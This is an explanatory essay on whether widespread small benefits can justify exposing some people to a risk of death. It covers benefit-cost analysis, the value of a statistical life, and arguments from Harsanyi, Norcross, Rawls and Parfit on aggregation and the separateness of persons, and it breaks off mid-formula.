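# Aggregation and the separateness of persons: can widespread benefits justify exposing some people to a risk of death?

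## What it means to say that benefits outweigh deaths

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding the gains and losses of different people into one total and judging an act by that total. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether morality allows this. The disagreement matters for products and technologies such as cars, pesticides and power stations, which make life somewhat better for very many people and kill some. Manufacturers and officials who want to keep such things in use usually offer a net-benefit defence, the argument that a hazard is justified because its total benefits exceed its total harms. The main objection appeals to the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person does not compensate for a loss to another, as it can within one life.

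Only useful hazards need a net-benefit defence. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the Stanford law professor Barbara Fried considers only conduct that is socially productive but puts other people at some risk. She reasons that society loses nothing it is willing to count when it bans a crime, so the ban forces no hard choice between one person's interests and another's. Banning a useful hazard, however, takes something away from the people who benefit from it. Fried also holds that lawful, risky activity of this sort accounts for virtually all the harm that people do to others unintentionally, so the net-benefit defence is relevant to everyday life.

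### The four steps

Someone who claims that benefits outweigh deaths lists the gains and harms, expresses both in one unit (nearly always money) and subtracts. Governments do the same in benefit-cost analysis. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a public page by the US Environmental Protection Agency, defines the benefits of a pollution rule as what people would be willing to pay for the lower risks and other improvements it brings. The costs are the resources used for compliance, which people bear as higher taxes or, more often, higher prices. If total benefits exceed total costs, the rule passes the test.

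A rule can pass a benefit-cost test even though, as EPA acknowledges, in most cases some people gain and others lose. If total benefits exceed total costs, the gainers could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off, but the rule passes whether or not they do. EPA adds that the test does not account for how benefits and costs are distributed, and that policy-makers will typically need other information as well. Concluding from a surplus alone that a hazard is justified therefore goes further than EPA does.

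Costs and benefits have to be put in a common unit before one can be subtracted from the other, and a recent dispute shows how much depends on that step. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particle and ozone pollution, though it would still quantify the cuts in emissions. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency's reason was that comparing the costs of control with monetised health benefits had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. Caroline Cecot, a law professor at George Washington University, objects in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) that leaving a large benefit without a dollar value is not neutral. The costs are still counted in dollars while the lives saved are left out of the calculation, so the rule looks worse even though the pollution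 is as deadly as before.

Cecot's objection is hard to dispute as a point about arithmetic. Its legal reach is narrower because, according to Mondaq, the Clean Air Act directs EPA to regulate air pollution without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. The effect is reversed when someone defends a hazard, because the deaths then count as harms, and leaving them unpriced makes the hazard look better than it is.

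### Trade-offs within one life and between lives

Weighing harms against benefits is uncontroversial when the same person receives both. A sensible patient accepts a painful hour at the dentist because it prevents weeks of toothache later. Now suppose that the hour of drilling relieved a stranger's toothache instead. The net reduction in pain would be the same, but the patient would bear all the pain of the treatment and the stranger would get all the benefit.

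Aggregation weighs benefits and harms to different people in the way a sensible patient weighs benefits and harms to herself. Fried defines aggregative reasoning as ranking principles for action at least in part by their expected benefits and costs, summed across everyone they might affect. By this definition, a person who gives the total some weight is reasoning aggregatively, even if other considerations also affect the ranking.

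Risk makes it harder to distinguish trade-offs within one life from trade-offs between lives. Someone who drives to work accepts a small chance of death for their own convenience, much as a dental patient accepts pain for their own benefit. By the end of the year, some drivers have died and the rest have enjoyed the convenience. The trade-off is within each driver's life if we judge by their prospects before the drive, but between lives if we judge by outcomes.

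### The price of a death

To express deaths in dollars, regulators use the value of a statistical life, the sum at which they price one expected death. They derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks. EPA explains it with an example. Suppose that 100,000 people say what they would pay to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, and that the average answer is $100. A reduction of that size would prevent one death in the group on average, and the group would pay $10 million for it. The value is the payment divided by the change in risk:

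$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

According to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), analysts who first applied benefit-cost analysis in the 1960s and 1970s priced a death at the victim's expected earnings, which reflects little of what a life is worth to family and friends. Economists now instead study what buyers spend on safer cars or smoke detectors, or ask people in surveys what they would pay to reduce a risk. The largest body of work measures how much more employers must pay workers to take riskier jobs. To set its 2013 figure, the department found 15 wage studies that drew on a full federal census of deaths at work. It set six aside, two of them because their results were implausibly high, and averaged the other nine to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars.

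The current figure is higher. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The method has not changed since 2013, so the whole increase comes from growth in prices and real incomes. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central estimate of $14.1 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

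Transportation officials apply the same value to everybody, whatever their age or income, which is a policy choice as well as a finding. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for people under 18, to $26 million, for use in sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result depends on its assumptions. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. Its Federal Register notice (2026) objected that a handful of survey studies could not support the doubling and that the value would halve on a person's eighteenth birthday. The commission also worried that the doubled figure would look like an attempt to inflate the benefits of regulation.

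Whatever monetary value is placed on a death, the evidence for it comes mostly from trade-offs within a single person's life, as when a worker weighs higher wages against a higher risk to herself. A net-benefit defence uses the same value to compare one person's death with other people's savings. This assumes that benefits and harms can be aggregated across people, which no wage study can support or refute.

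### Forty deaths, four ways

In an example with invented numbers, a product gives each of its ten million users a gain of $100 a year and kills 40 people a year. The analyst assigns each death a cost of $10 million, the round figure EPA uses in its illustration.

- Gains: 10,000,000 × $100 = $1 billion
- Harms: 40 × $10 million = $400 million
- Net benefit: $600 million a year

Whether the gains exceed the harms does not depend much on the exact value assigned to each death. At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, the harms come to $568 million, still well short of the gains. The harms exceed the gains only when each death is valued above $25 million. At the $26 million that the Consumer Product Safety Commission briefly allowed for minors, the product would narrowly fail if all 40 victims were children.

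The number 40 is an expected number of deaths, found by adding up the chance of dying for each person at risk. Very different distributions of risk can add up to 40.

| Case | Who is at risk | Each person's chance of death in a year | What happens in a year | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPREAD | All ten million users, each independently | 1 in 250,000 | About 40 users die, and nobody knows beforehand which | 40 |
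| CONCENTRATED | 1,000 workers who do not use the product | 4% | About 40 of the workers die | 40 |
| NAMED | 40 identified people | Certainty | Those 40 people die | 40 |
| SHARED | All ten million users together | 1 in 250,000 | Almost certainly nobody dies; otherwise all ten million do | 40 |

In SPREAD, each user can calculate their own expected net benefit. At $10 million per death, a 1 in 250,000 risk of death costs $40. Each user gains $100, so the expected net benefit is $60 per user, or $600 million in total for the ten million users. The number of deaths would vary from year to year, mostly between about 28 and 52, and a year with none is practically impossible. The people who die come from the same group as the people who gain.

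CONCENTRATED separates those groups. The users get their $100 and face no risk. The workers gain nothing from the product, and each faces a risk 10,000 times as great as a user's risk in SPREAD. At the example's price for risk, this amounts to a loss of $400,000 for each worker.

That figure applies the method outside its range. The Department of Transportation assumes that what people will pay rises in proportion to the size of the risk, but warns that this assumption breaks down once the payment becomes a substantial part of a year's income. It concludes that a constant value is not appropriate for substantially larger risks. EPA says its rules typically reduce risk by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and 4% is forty times that. A worker's income also limits what she could pay to avoid such a risk, though not what she might demand to accept it. The example still uses a price of $10 million so that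 the totals stay equal.

In NAMED, forty particular people will die, and everyone knows their names before the year begins. Whether they are also users hardly affects the sum, since their gains would come to $4,000 out of $1 billion. The official method gives no support to the price in this case. EPA stresses that the value of a statistical life does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. A defender can still count $400 million among the harms, but only by treating one certain death as equal to 250,000 separate risks of 1 in 250,000.

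In SHARED, each user faces the same chance of death as in SPREAD and is again $60 ahead in prospect, but the users live or die together. At the example's price of $10 million per death, the loss if all ten million die is $100 trillion, and a 1 in 250,000 chance of that loss comes to the same $400 million as before. Either no one dies or everyone does, so no user gains while another dies. A shared risk is one that, if it comes about, kills everyone exposed to it.

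Anyone who goes by the total alone must judge the four cases alike, and most people probably do not. Someone who would accept SPREAD without much thought may well balk at NAMED and be unsure about SHARED. There is little direct evidence on such reactions. The nearest support is a remark of Fried's about a rescuer who can save either five people or one. Fried expects that someone who is five times as likely to be among the five as to be the one alone will give one answer about what the rescuer should do, and will almost certainly give another once she knows that she is the one alone. Fried cites no survey for this, but it fits the contrast between SPREAD and NAMED, which differ in whether the victims know beforehand who they are.

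Differing reactions to the four cases could be errors, like those people often make with very large numbers and very small probabilities. If they are not errors, a defender who has shown that $1 billion exceeds $400 million must still explain why it is acceptable for the 40 deaths to be distributed as they are.

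## The case for adding up gains and losses across people

Someone who defends the product by adding up its gains and losses can answer that the distribution of the deaths does not matter in itself. Every person's life counts the same, so 40 deaths are equally bad whoever dies. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, have reasoned this way since at least the eighteenth century. For most of that time they gave little argument for adding up well-being across people.

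### Equal concern

The simplest argument starts from the idea that each person matters equally. Suppose a lifeboat crew can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol from drowning. Ann's death alone would be as bad as Bob's death alone, since the two outcomes differ only in who dies. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call this the Principle of Impartiality, which holds that outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Bob's death alone would be better than the deaths of both Bob and Carol, because Carol would live and nobody would be worse off. So Ann's death alone would also be better than that, and the crew has reason to save Bob and Carol.

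This reasoning does not assume that anyone suffers the combined loss of two deaths. The philosopher John Taurek still denied that the numbers count in such a choice, and Derek Parfit replied by appealing to equal concern.

The lifeboat argument works because Ann, Bob and Carol all stand to lose the same thing. With hazardous products, deaths must be weighed against convenience, and equal concern does not settle how many conveniences equal a death, or whether any number does. Someone can count everybody equally and still give extra weight to the worst off. The early utilitarians ignored this problem. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies for each individual and "take the balance", but Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that he never justified summing in particular. John Stuart Mill said little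 more than that happiness is good for whoever has it, so the happiness of all must be good for all of them together.

### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi tried to fill the gap, first in a two-page note of 1953 and then in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proposed that people should judge morally between two ways of arranging society by asking which they would prefer if they had an equal chance of being put in the place of any member. They would take on that member's tastes too, so a chooser who hates fishing must value a fisherman's life as the fisherman does. Even a selfish chooser has to consider everybody's interests, because she could end up as anyone.

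Harsanyi assumed that a rational chooser follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, according to the gambles a person would accept. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain this with fruit. If you like bananas most and coconuts least, and would as soon have a strawberry as a 50-50 chance of a banana or a coconut, then a strawberry lies halfway between them on your scale. The value of a gamble is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. With *n* people in society, the chooser has a 1/*n* chance of getting each person's utility:

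expected utility = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) ÷ *n*

This is the average, so she picks the arrangement with the highest average utility. When the number of people is fixed, that arrangement also has the highest total.

This chooser would hardly distinguish between the four cases of forty deaths. In CONCENTRATED, the chance that she is one of the 1,000 workers and dies is almost exactly 1 in 250,000. She faces the same chance in SPREAD and SHARED, and in NAMED too if the forty are users. In each case her expected net gain is about $60, like that of a user in SPREAD. If Harsanyi is right, his argument supports the net-benefit defence in a way that wage studies alone could not, because it turns a trade-off between lives into a trade-off within the chooser's own prospects. John Rawls replied that people who did not know their own place would protect the worst position rather than gamble on the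 average.

### The theorem without the chooser

Harsanyi's 1955 paper also contains an argument that does not need an imaginary chooser. It has three main assumptions, which Greaves sets out exactly and which in plain words are these:

- The moral ranking of risky prospects, from better to worse overall, obeys expected utility theory.
- The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each individual obeys it too.
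- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means judged by each person's prospects before the outcome is known.

From these assumptions it follows that the moral value of a prospect is a sum of individual utilities, each on a suitable scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with two people. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and coconuts are what both like least. A coin toss decides what they get. Under one plan, heads brings both their favourite fruit and tails brings both a coconut. Under the other, heads brings Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails brings Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Each person has the same half chance of a favourite fruit under either plan, so by the Pareto principle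 the plans are equally good. By expected utility theory, the value *V* of each plan is the average of its two possible outcomes:

½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither) = ½*V*(Ann only) + ½*V*(Bob only)

If the outcome in which neither gets a favourite has value zero, then the value of benefiting both is the sum of the values of benefiting each, or *V*(both) = *V*(Ann only) + *V*(Bob only). The argument also needs the Principle of Impartiality to ensure that Ann's utility counts as much as Bob's.

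People who care about equality have reason to reject the Pareto principle, even though it looks harmless. It requires indifference between the two plans, although the first always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off and the second always favours one of them. It likewise makes SPREAD and SHARED equally good, because each user's prospects are the same in both.

Expected utility theory also leaves no room for fairness. If a doctor has one dose of medicine for two equally sick patients, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them. Under the theory the toss is no better, because its value is the average of two equally good outcomes. Grant, Kajii and colleagues find a similar problem with Harsanyi's impartial chooser, who must be indifferent between a lottery over who she will be and a lottery over what will happen to people. This indifference forces her to ignore both fairness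 and differences in attitudes to risk.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that utilities in Harsanyi's sense may not measure well-being. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Summing such utilities gives prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Greaves replies that before decision theory "well-being" probably had no exact numerical meaning for Harsanyi to get wrong. The dispute has limited bearing on hazardous products, because prioritarians also add across people. They change how many small gains it takes to offset a death, but enough small gains still do.

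Two omissions from the theorem matter more. It covers only a fixed population, so it does not apply to hazards that would change how many people ever live. It also ranks prospects without determining what anyone may do to bring about a better one, so a person could accept every step of the argument and still think it wrong to kill someone for the sake of a larger total benefit.

People may not actually think the way Harsanyi's approach supposes. *To Be or not To Be Involved*, a 2006 questionnaire study, compared how respondents ranked risky payoffs with how they ranked distributions of income among other people. It reports important, systematic differences between the two rankings, whatever the respondents' cultural background. Harsanyi could answer that he was describing how people ought to judge, but the result still weakens any appeal to common opinion in support of his view.

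### From one death to many headaches

In *Comparing Harms*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross (1997) argues for a similar conclusion without Harsanyi's theorem. He attacks the belief that one premature death is worse than any number of fairly minor headaches. He begins with a stronger principle, that anything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches. Nobody should accept this principle, because it implies that one mildly sprained ankle is worse than billions of headaches. If enough headaches can outweigh a sprain, then presumably enough sprains can outweigh a broken ankle, and so on for more serious harms. Starting from the most serious harm, the chain runs as follows.

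1. One death is less bad than some number of severe mutilations.
2. Those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and the same holds for each lesser injury in turn until we reach broken ankles.
3. The broken ankles are less bad than some larger number of mild sprains.
4. The sprains are less bad than some still larger number of mild headaches.
5. If one thing is less bad than a second, and the second is less bad than a third, then the first is less bad than the third. This property is called transitivity.

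Norcross concludes that one death is less bad than some finite number of mild headaches. In a shorter version with figures, he argues that one death is less bad than a million broken legs, which are less bad than ten billion mild headaches.

Anyone who rejects the chain's conclusion has to deny either transitivity or one of the comparisons. The most natural comparison to deny is the first, on the ground that death takes everything a person has. Norcross replies that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He finds denying a later comparison even less plausible, since some injury short of death would then have to be worse than any number of slightly milder injuries.

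The reply is strong, but each comparison has to hold. Norcross needs a finite list of actual harms, ending in death, each close enough to the next for the comparison to be convincing. It is not enough to show that many cases of any harm can outweigh one case of some worse harm, because a series of ever worse injuries might never reach death, just as a climber who always covers half the remaining distance never reaches the top.

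The other way out is to deny that "better than" is transitive, and Norcross uses a runaway trolley to show the problem with this. Its driver can send it down one of three tracks, causing either one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, then whichever track the driver picks, another is better, so he has no permissible choice.

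Larry Temkin, developing an example from Stuart Rachels, argues against transitivity. Two years of torture seem better than four years of slightly milder pain, four years of that seem better than eight of something milder still, and so on down to a hangnail that lasts for millions of years. Yet a lifelong hangnail seems better than two years of torture, however long the life. Norcross distrusts that last judgment. He calculates that the final life in the series lasts 32 million years, so two years of torture would take up the same share of it as 2.6 minutes of an ordinary lifetime, and nobody can imagine either the life or the hangnail. This is a fair point, but it also casts doubt on Norcross's own chain, which depends on confident judgments about billions of sprains and headaches. Defenders of limited aggregation try to stop the chain differently, by letting small harms add up only against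 harms of comparable seriousness.

Even if the chain holds, it shows only that some finite number of headaches is enough. If it had ten steps, and each needed a hundred lesser harms to outweigh one greater harm, the total would be 100¹⁰ headaches, or a hundred billion billion, which is far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A net-benefit defence of an actual product works only if a much smaller number is enough.

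A second argument by Norcross, in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), comes closer to supplying one. He starts from the principle that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. He then holds that it is better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a moderate 24-hour headache. By transitivity, one death is better than five million moderate day-long headaches.

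The second step agrees with how people treat risks to themselves. If a death is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is valued at $10, and many people would pay that to avoid a day's headache. However, the two steps are convincing for different reasons. The first is convincing if we think about how things will turn out, since about five people will die instead of one. But someone who thought only about outcomes might reject the second step, because it accepts five expected deaths to prevent headaches. The second is convincing if we think about each person's prospects, since a tiny risk is worth taking to avoid a day of pain. Someone who thought only about prospects might reject the first step, because the one person faces certain death and nobody else faces more than a tiny risk.

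### Speed limits

Norcross (1997) also appeals to a trade-off people already accept. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year but would inconvenience drivers. Most people, he says, do not think the country is morally obliged to impose one. Those who do must then consider whether it should also lower the limit to 40 or 30, or abolish private cars. *Pricelessness and Life* (Keating 2005) describes the same attitude in accident law, where lives must be traded against "goods as mundane as mere convenience". If trading lives for convenience is acceptable on the roads, Norcross asks, what makes it wrong to trade a life for relief from headaches?

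He cites no poll and no count of deaths from higher speed limits. His one mortality figure is an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that air pollution may kill 64,000 Americans early each year. The figure is relevant because fast driving burns more fuel, but it is not an estimate of deaths from fast driving. Morris (2011) reports a more direct estimate, by Lee Friedman, Donald Hedeker and Elihu Richter, that the repeal of the federal 55 mph limit in 1995 led to 12,545 deaths by 2005. That is more than 1,100 deaths a year, or roughly 1 a year for every 250,000 Americans.

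It is less clear that the convenience was worth the deaths. According to Vox, researchers have consistently found that the added deaths from higher speed limits outweigh the time saved. If so, aggregation supports a lower limit, and the public's acceptance of the higher one is not good evidence that the public aggregates. Norcross can instead use a limit whose benefits do outweigh the deaths, since some people will die at any speed people would still want to drive.

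The more serious difficulty is that drivers benefit from fast roads and choose to use them. Norcross replies that the victims also include pedestrians, children who had no say, and people who breathe the pollution without ever going near a car. Adults often have no other way to reach a shop or a doctor. He adds that killing someone to cure headaches would seem no better if the victim were one of the sufferers and her own headache were cured first.

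The reply about pedestrians and children is good and applies beyond roads. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, observes that environmental risks of death tend to fall on people who do not benefit from the activity that causes them, such as a factory's neighbours. The reply about the headache sufferer is weaker. She gets an hour's relief in exchange for certain death, whereas a driver gets shorter journeys in exchange for a very small risk. For most road users the higher limit therefore resembles SPREAD, while killing the headache sufferer resembles NAMED, so accepting the higher limit does not mean accepting the killing.

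Norcross answers this too by denying that it matters whether anyone knows who the victims will be. He imagines a Texas law under which the state would pick two voters at random and execute them. Each voter's risk would be tiny, yet the law would be no better than one that named the two in advance. This shows that a small risk does not make every killing acceptable. But the example differs from a speed limit, because the state would be executing people deliberately and no voter would gain anything.

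Norcross argues that it does not help to say that officials who set a speed limit do not kill anyone, or do not intend the deaths they foresee, unless the distinction is absolute. If killing one person is only as bad as letting a hundred die, a larger number of small benefits can still justify it. If it is worse than letting any number die, a sharpshooter may not kill one man to prevent a bomb from destroying all life on Earth, including him. Norcross also imagines Fred, who is rushing to deliver a cure for a town's headaches when he passes a drowning baby. Most people would condemn Fred for leaving the baby, although he neither kills it nor intends its death. The example shows that killing is not what makes the original case seem wrong, and that people strongly resist trading one visible life for many small comforts.

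In *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, Norcross (2008) divides the objection from the separateness of persons into two parts. Some critics deny that gains to different people can add up to a better outcome. Others accept that they can, but deny that a better outcome makes it right to impose a loss on someone. Norcross thinks the first position is untenable and the second depends on moral distinctions that nearly all consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, reject.

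A defender who follows him on both points must accept that enough trivial gains justify any death. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, a gain of one cent each to slightly more than a billion people outweighs it. This holds whether the victim was an unlucky user or someone identified beforehand, and whether or not she received a cent herself.

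## Rawls's objection: choosing for society as if for one person

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that adding up different people's gains and losses appeals to people because it resembles how a sensible person manages her own life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), he argued that the resemblance is misleading because a society is not a person.

1. One person may rationally accept a loss now for a larger gain later, at least when the choice affects nobody else.
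2. Utilitarians most naturally arrive at their principle by applying this rule to a whole society. To do so they imagine an impartial spectator, who feels everybody's desires as if they were his own and weighs them as one person would.
3. The right principle for regulating anything depends on the nature of that thing.
4. A society is not one subject. It consists of distinct people with separate aims and separate lives.
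5. So the rule for one person does not carry over, and we should not expect the principles of a just society to be utilitarian.

Rawls took the spectator from David Hume and Adam Smith. The spectator puts himself in each person's place, feels their pleasures and pains, and lets the pains cancel the pleasures, so he approves in proportion to the net total. In CONCENTRATED, he would feel ten million small gains and about forty deaths and approve on balance, although nobody in the example has that combined experience. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "mistakes impersonality for impartiality". In his view, an impartial judge applies the principles that the people in dispute would have chosen from a fair starting point.

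The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Rawls quotes, had asked why the dental patient's trade would not be just as rational if Jones had the pain and Robinson got the relief. Rawls's answer is the fourth step, and others had given it before him. In a doctoral dissertation on the separateness of persons, Steuwer traces the idea to Richard Price, who in 1758 denied that making many people miserable and more people happy is like giving a single being more enjoyment than suffering. David Gauthier argued in *Practical Reasoning* (1963) that anyone who combines different people's desires into one system treats humanity as a super-person, and that no such being exists.

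In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel imagined someone choosing principles in the knowledge that he will split into all the people they affect and live each of their lives separately. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (McKerlie 1988) reports that Nagel thought this made plausible the view that there can be "no interpersonal compensation for sacrifice". Rawls found it unclear what such a person would choose, though he thought that his own principles now looked more plausible than adding up gains and losses across people.

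The five steps support a weaker conclusion than Rawls's best-known sentence, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He says that extending one person's choice to society is not the only way to arrive at utilitarianism. Harsanyi's theorem, for instance, reaches it without a spectator. Rawls also grants that, for all he has said so far, people choosing fair terms for their society might choose to maximise utility. The argument therefore removes one reason for adding up gains and losses across people. To reject aggregation in matters of justice, Rawls needs an account of what people would choose instead.

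### Choosing without knowing one's place

The book's opening chapter, "Justice as Fairness", describes people who must agree on the basic terms of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, their talents or what they value in life, so nobody can tailor the terms to suit themselves.

Rawls argues that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience, which a society may not trade away for economic gains. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows some people to have better prospects only where this also improves the position of the worst off. Rawls calls that last requirement the difference principle.

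Part of Rawls's objection is that under a utilitarian constitution, whether slavery is wrong depends on whether it lowers total happiness. Utilitarians reply that in practice it always does. Rawls answers that people would rather secure their liberties directly than have them depend on uncertain "actuarial calculations". This is a serious worry about the net-benefit defence too, since a small change in one estimate can reverse the result.

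In a preface written in 1990, Rawls admitted that the case for the difference principle was less evident than the case for the liberties. He added that his primary aim would be achieved even if people chose to maximise average utility within the limits set by equal liberty and fair opportunity. So he objected to making the adding up of benefits across people the only principle, with nothing to limit it, but not to every use of it.

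### Why Rawls rejected equal chances

Harsanyi's chooser, like Rawls's, does not know her place in society, but she picks the arrangement with the highest average utility. Rawls illustrates the danger of this reasoning with a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness in their circumstances, and that he would have accepted the risk of being a slave himself. To answer him, the slaves have to show that people behind the veil would refuse such an agreement. They cannot simply reply that nobody made it, because Rawls's own agreement is also hypothetical.

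Rawls thinks they would refuse for two reasons. The first is that Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone, though nothing she knows about her society supports this. She treats the possibilities as equally likely only because she has no information about them, like someone who must draw from one of two urns and does not know which. Rawls holds that people would not rest so important a choice on such probabilities. They are choosing once, for their descendants as well as themselves, and his two principles offer them a safe alternative. He denies that they must be unusually timid to choose this way, since people behind the veil do not know their own attitude to risk.

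Rawls's second reason is that Harsanyi's chooser takes on each person's tastes, so each utility she adds is based on a different person's aims. He doubts that the sum is anybody's expectation at all. He calls such choosers "bare-persons", with no deep aims of their own. The people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance know that they have such aims, though not what they are, and they choose the basic liberties to protect them.

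The first objection is the weaker one. Harsanyi can say that he assigns equal chances to count everybody equally, not to guess where the chooser will end up. Rawls complains that equal chances build in the utilitarian principle, yet he too describes his starting point so that it leads to a certain conception of justice. Rawls's second objection is a difficulty for anyone who compares whole lives. It matters less where the losses are deaths, because nearly everyone wants to go on living, whatever else they want. Rawls allows that people may value basic goods alike even when their final ends differ.

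Neither objection affects the ordinary user in SPREAD, who actually runs a tiny risk and weighs it against her gain by her own values. If Rawls is right, we cannot extend that calculation to CONCENTRATED, where the risk is tiny only for an imaginary chooser who might turn out to be a worker.

### What follows for a single product

Rawls's principles apply to what he calls the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements. They do not determine whether a regulator should ban a particular pesticide. He warns that there is no reason to suppose in advance that they hold beyond the basic structure, and he mostly considers a society in which everyone acts justly.

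Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out in *The Separateness of Persons Objection* that if we always put the worst-off person first, we should give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth rather than prevent a nuclear war that would happen after that person's death. This is a good reason not to use the difference principle for every choice, but it doesn't count against Rawls, who never proposed doing so.

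His principles do bear on the rules under which companies sell dangerous products. Someone who accepts them can ask whether workers are free to leave hazardous jobs, whether injured people can sue, and whether the dangers keep falling on those with the poorest prospects. If the 1,000 workers in CONCENTRATED took their jobs because they had no others, the main injustice may lie in the arrangements that left them without a choice, which banning the product would not fix.

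Rawls also considers the economist F. Y. Edgeworth's argument that if officials maximised utility in every decision, each individual would probably do best over time, since people who lose on one occasion would gain on others. Rawls replies that this works only if the effects are small, similar in size and independent of one another, and if the gains fall at random or some mechanism spreads them evenly over time. His example is a country that abolishes tariffs on imported food so that industrial workers can eat more cheaply. The total gain may be large, but the change can permanently weaken the position of landowners, and later decisions need not restore it. He concludes that utility can serve at best as a standard for "lesser questions of policy".

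By that test, adding up is more defensible for SPREAD than for CONCENTRATED, where the same thousand people carry the risk all year. It is least defensible for a project large enough to make lasting changes to who is rich or safe. Edgeworth's argument also has a gap that Rawls does not discuss, which is that people killed by one policy cannot make up their loss under later ones, as people who lost money could.

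### Losses without compensation

Rawls's critics agree that a society is not a person but deny that this tells us much about aggregation. Steuwer, who defends the importance of separateness, concedes that utilitarians know humanity is not a super-person and do not usually argue as if it were. Rawls's objection therefore needs a further explanation of why gains and losses to different people should be treated differently from those within one life.

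Norcross divides the objection into a claim about value and a claim about action, and Rawls's point chiefly concerns action. Rawls describes utilitarians as first deciding what is good and then defining right action as whatever produces the most of it. Because he objects chiefly to the second step, he could admit that CONCENTRATED has the better total and still call it unjust. In *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, Norcross replies that such objections rest on distinctions consequentialists reject. This reply is stronger against people who rely on the difference between killing and letting die than against Rawls, who relies on what people would agree to. It also doesn't show that the distinctions consequentialists reject lack moral importance.

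Chappell and Meissner distinguish three readings of the objection, the most common of which is about compensation. A person who suffers for somebody else's benefit gets nothing in return, and Robert Nozick used this fact to argue for strict rights against being sacrificed.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a benefit to Bob cannot compensate Ann for her loss. This is true by the definition of "compensate", and utilitarians can accept it. The second is that a benefit to Bob can never morally outweigh Ann's loss. Parfit called this the objection to balancing, and it does not follow from the first claim. A parent who gives one child's spare coat to another child who is freezing has not compensated the first child, but the freezing child's need still outweighs the first child's loss.

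The claim that nothing outweighs an uncompensated loss is also far too strong, since it would forbid taxing rich people to feed poor ones. As Chappell and Meissner put it, the people who benefit are individuals too, each with only one life, and the loser cannot reasonably demand a veto over every policy that leaves her worse off. They also cite David Brink's remark that Rawls's own principles often require uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. So Rawls cannot consistently object to every uncompensated loss. McKerlie argues that even if Rawls's reasoning from separateness refuted utilitarianism, it would not establish Rawls's own principles.

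Parfit also attacked the contrast between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between people. He held that only psychological and physical connections, which can be weaker or stronger, unite a person's life over time. A burden on a child for the sake of the adult she will become may then be rather like a burden on one person for the sake of another. *Natural Separateness* (2009) replies that separateness matters morally even if it is a shallow metaphysical fact. The dispute matters little when the burden is death, since a worker who dies has no later self to enjoy the benefits.

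On the second reading, the objection is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough anti-venom for one of two poison victims. Because the total will be the same either way, she feels no more torn than if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her attitude is plainly wrong, but utilitarians need not share it. An art lover may burn one painting to save five and still regret losing it, because she valued each for itself. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that a greater gain outweighs a death without cancelling it. The reply succeeds, but it concerns what people should feel about the victims, and an official who deeply regretted the forty deaths could still approve the product.

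### Do totals ever matter?

The remaining reading is that it is wrong to add up the interests of different people at all. This is a much stronger claim than that losers receive no compensation, and the separateness of persons does not establish it. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a view that adds up interests but gives priority to the worse off is compatible with it. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, gives a formula that shows how such a view might work. If two people have well-being *w*₁ and *w*₂, the value of the outcome is

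½(*w*₁ + *w*₂) − ¼|*w*₁ − *w*₂|

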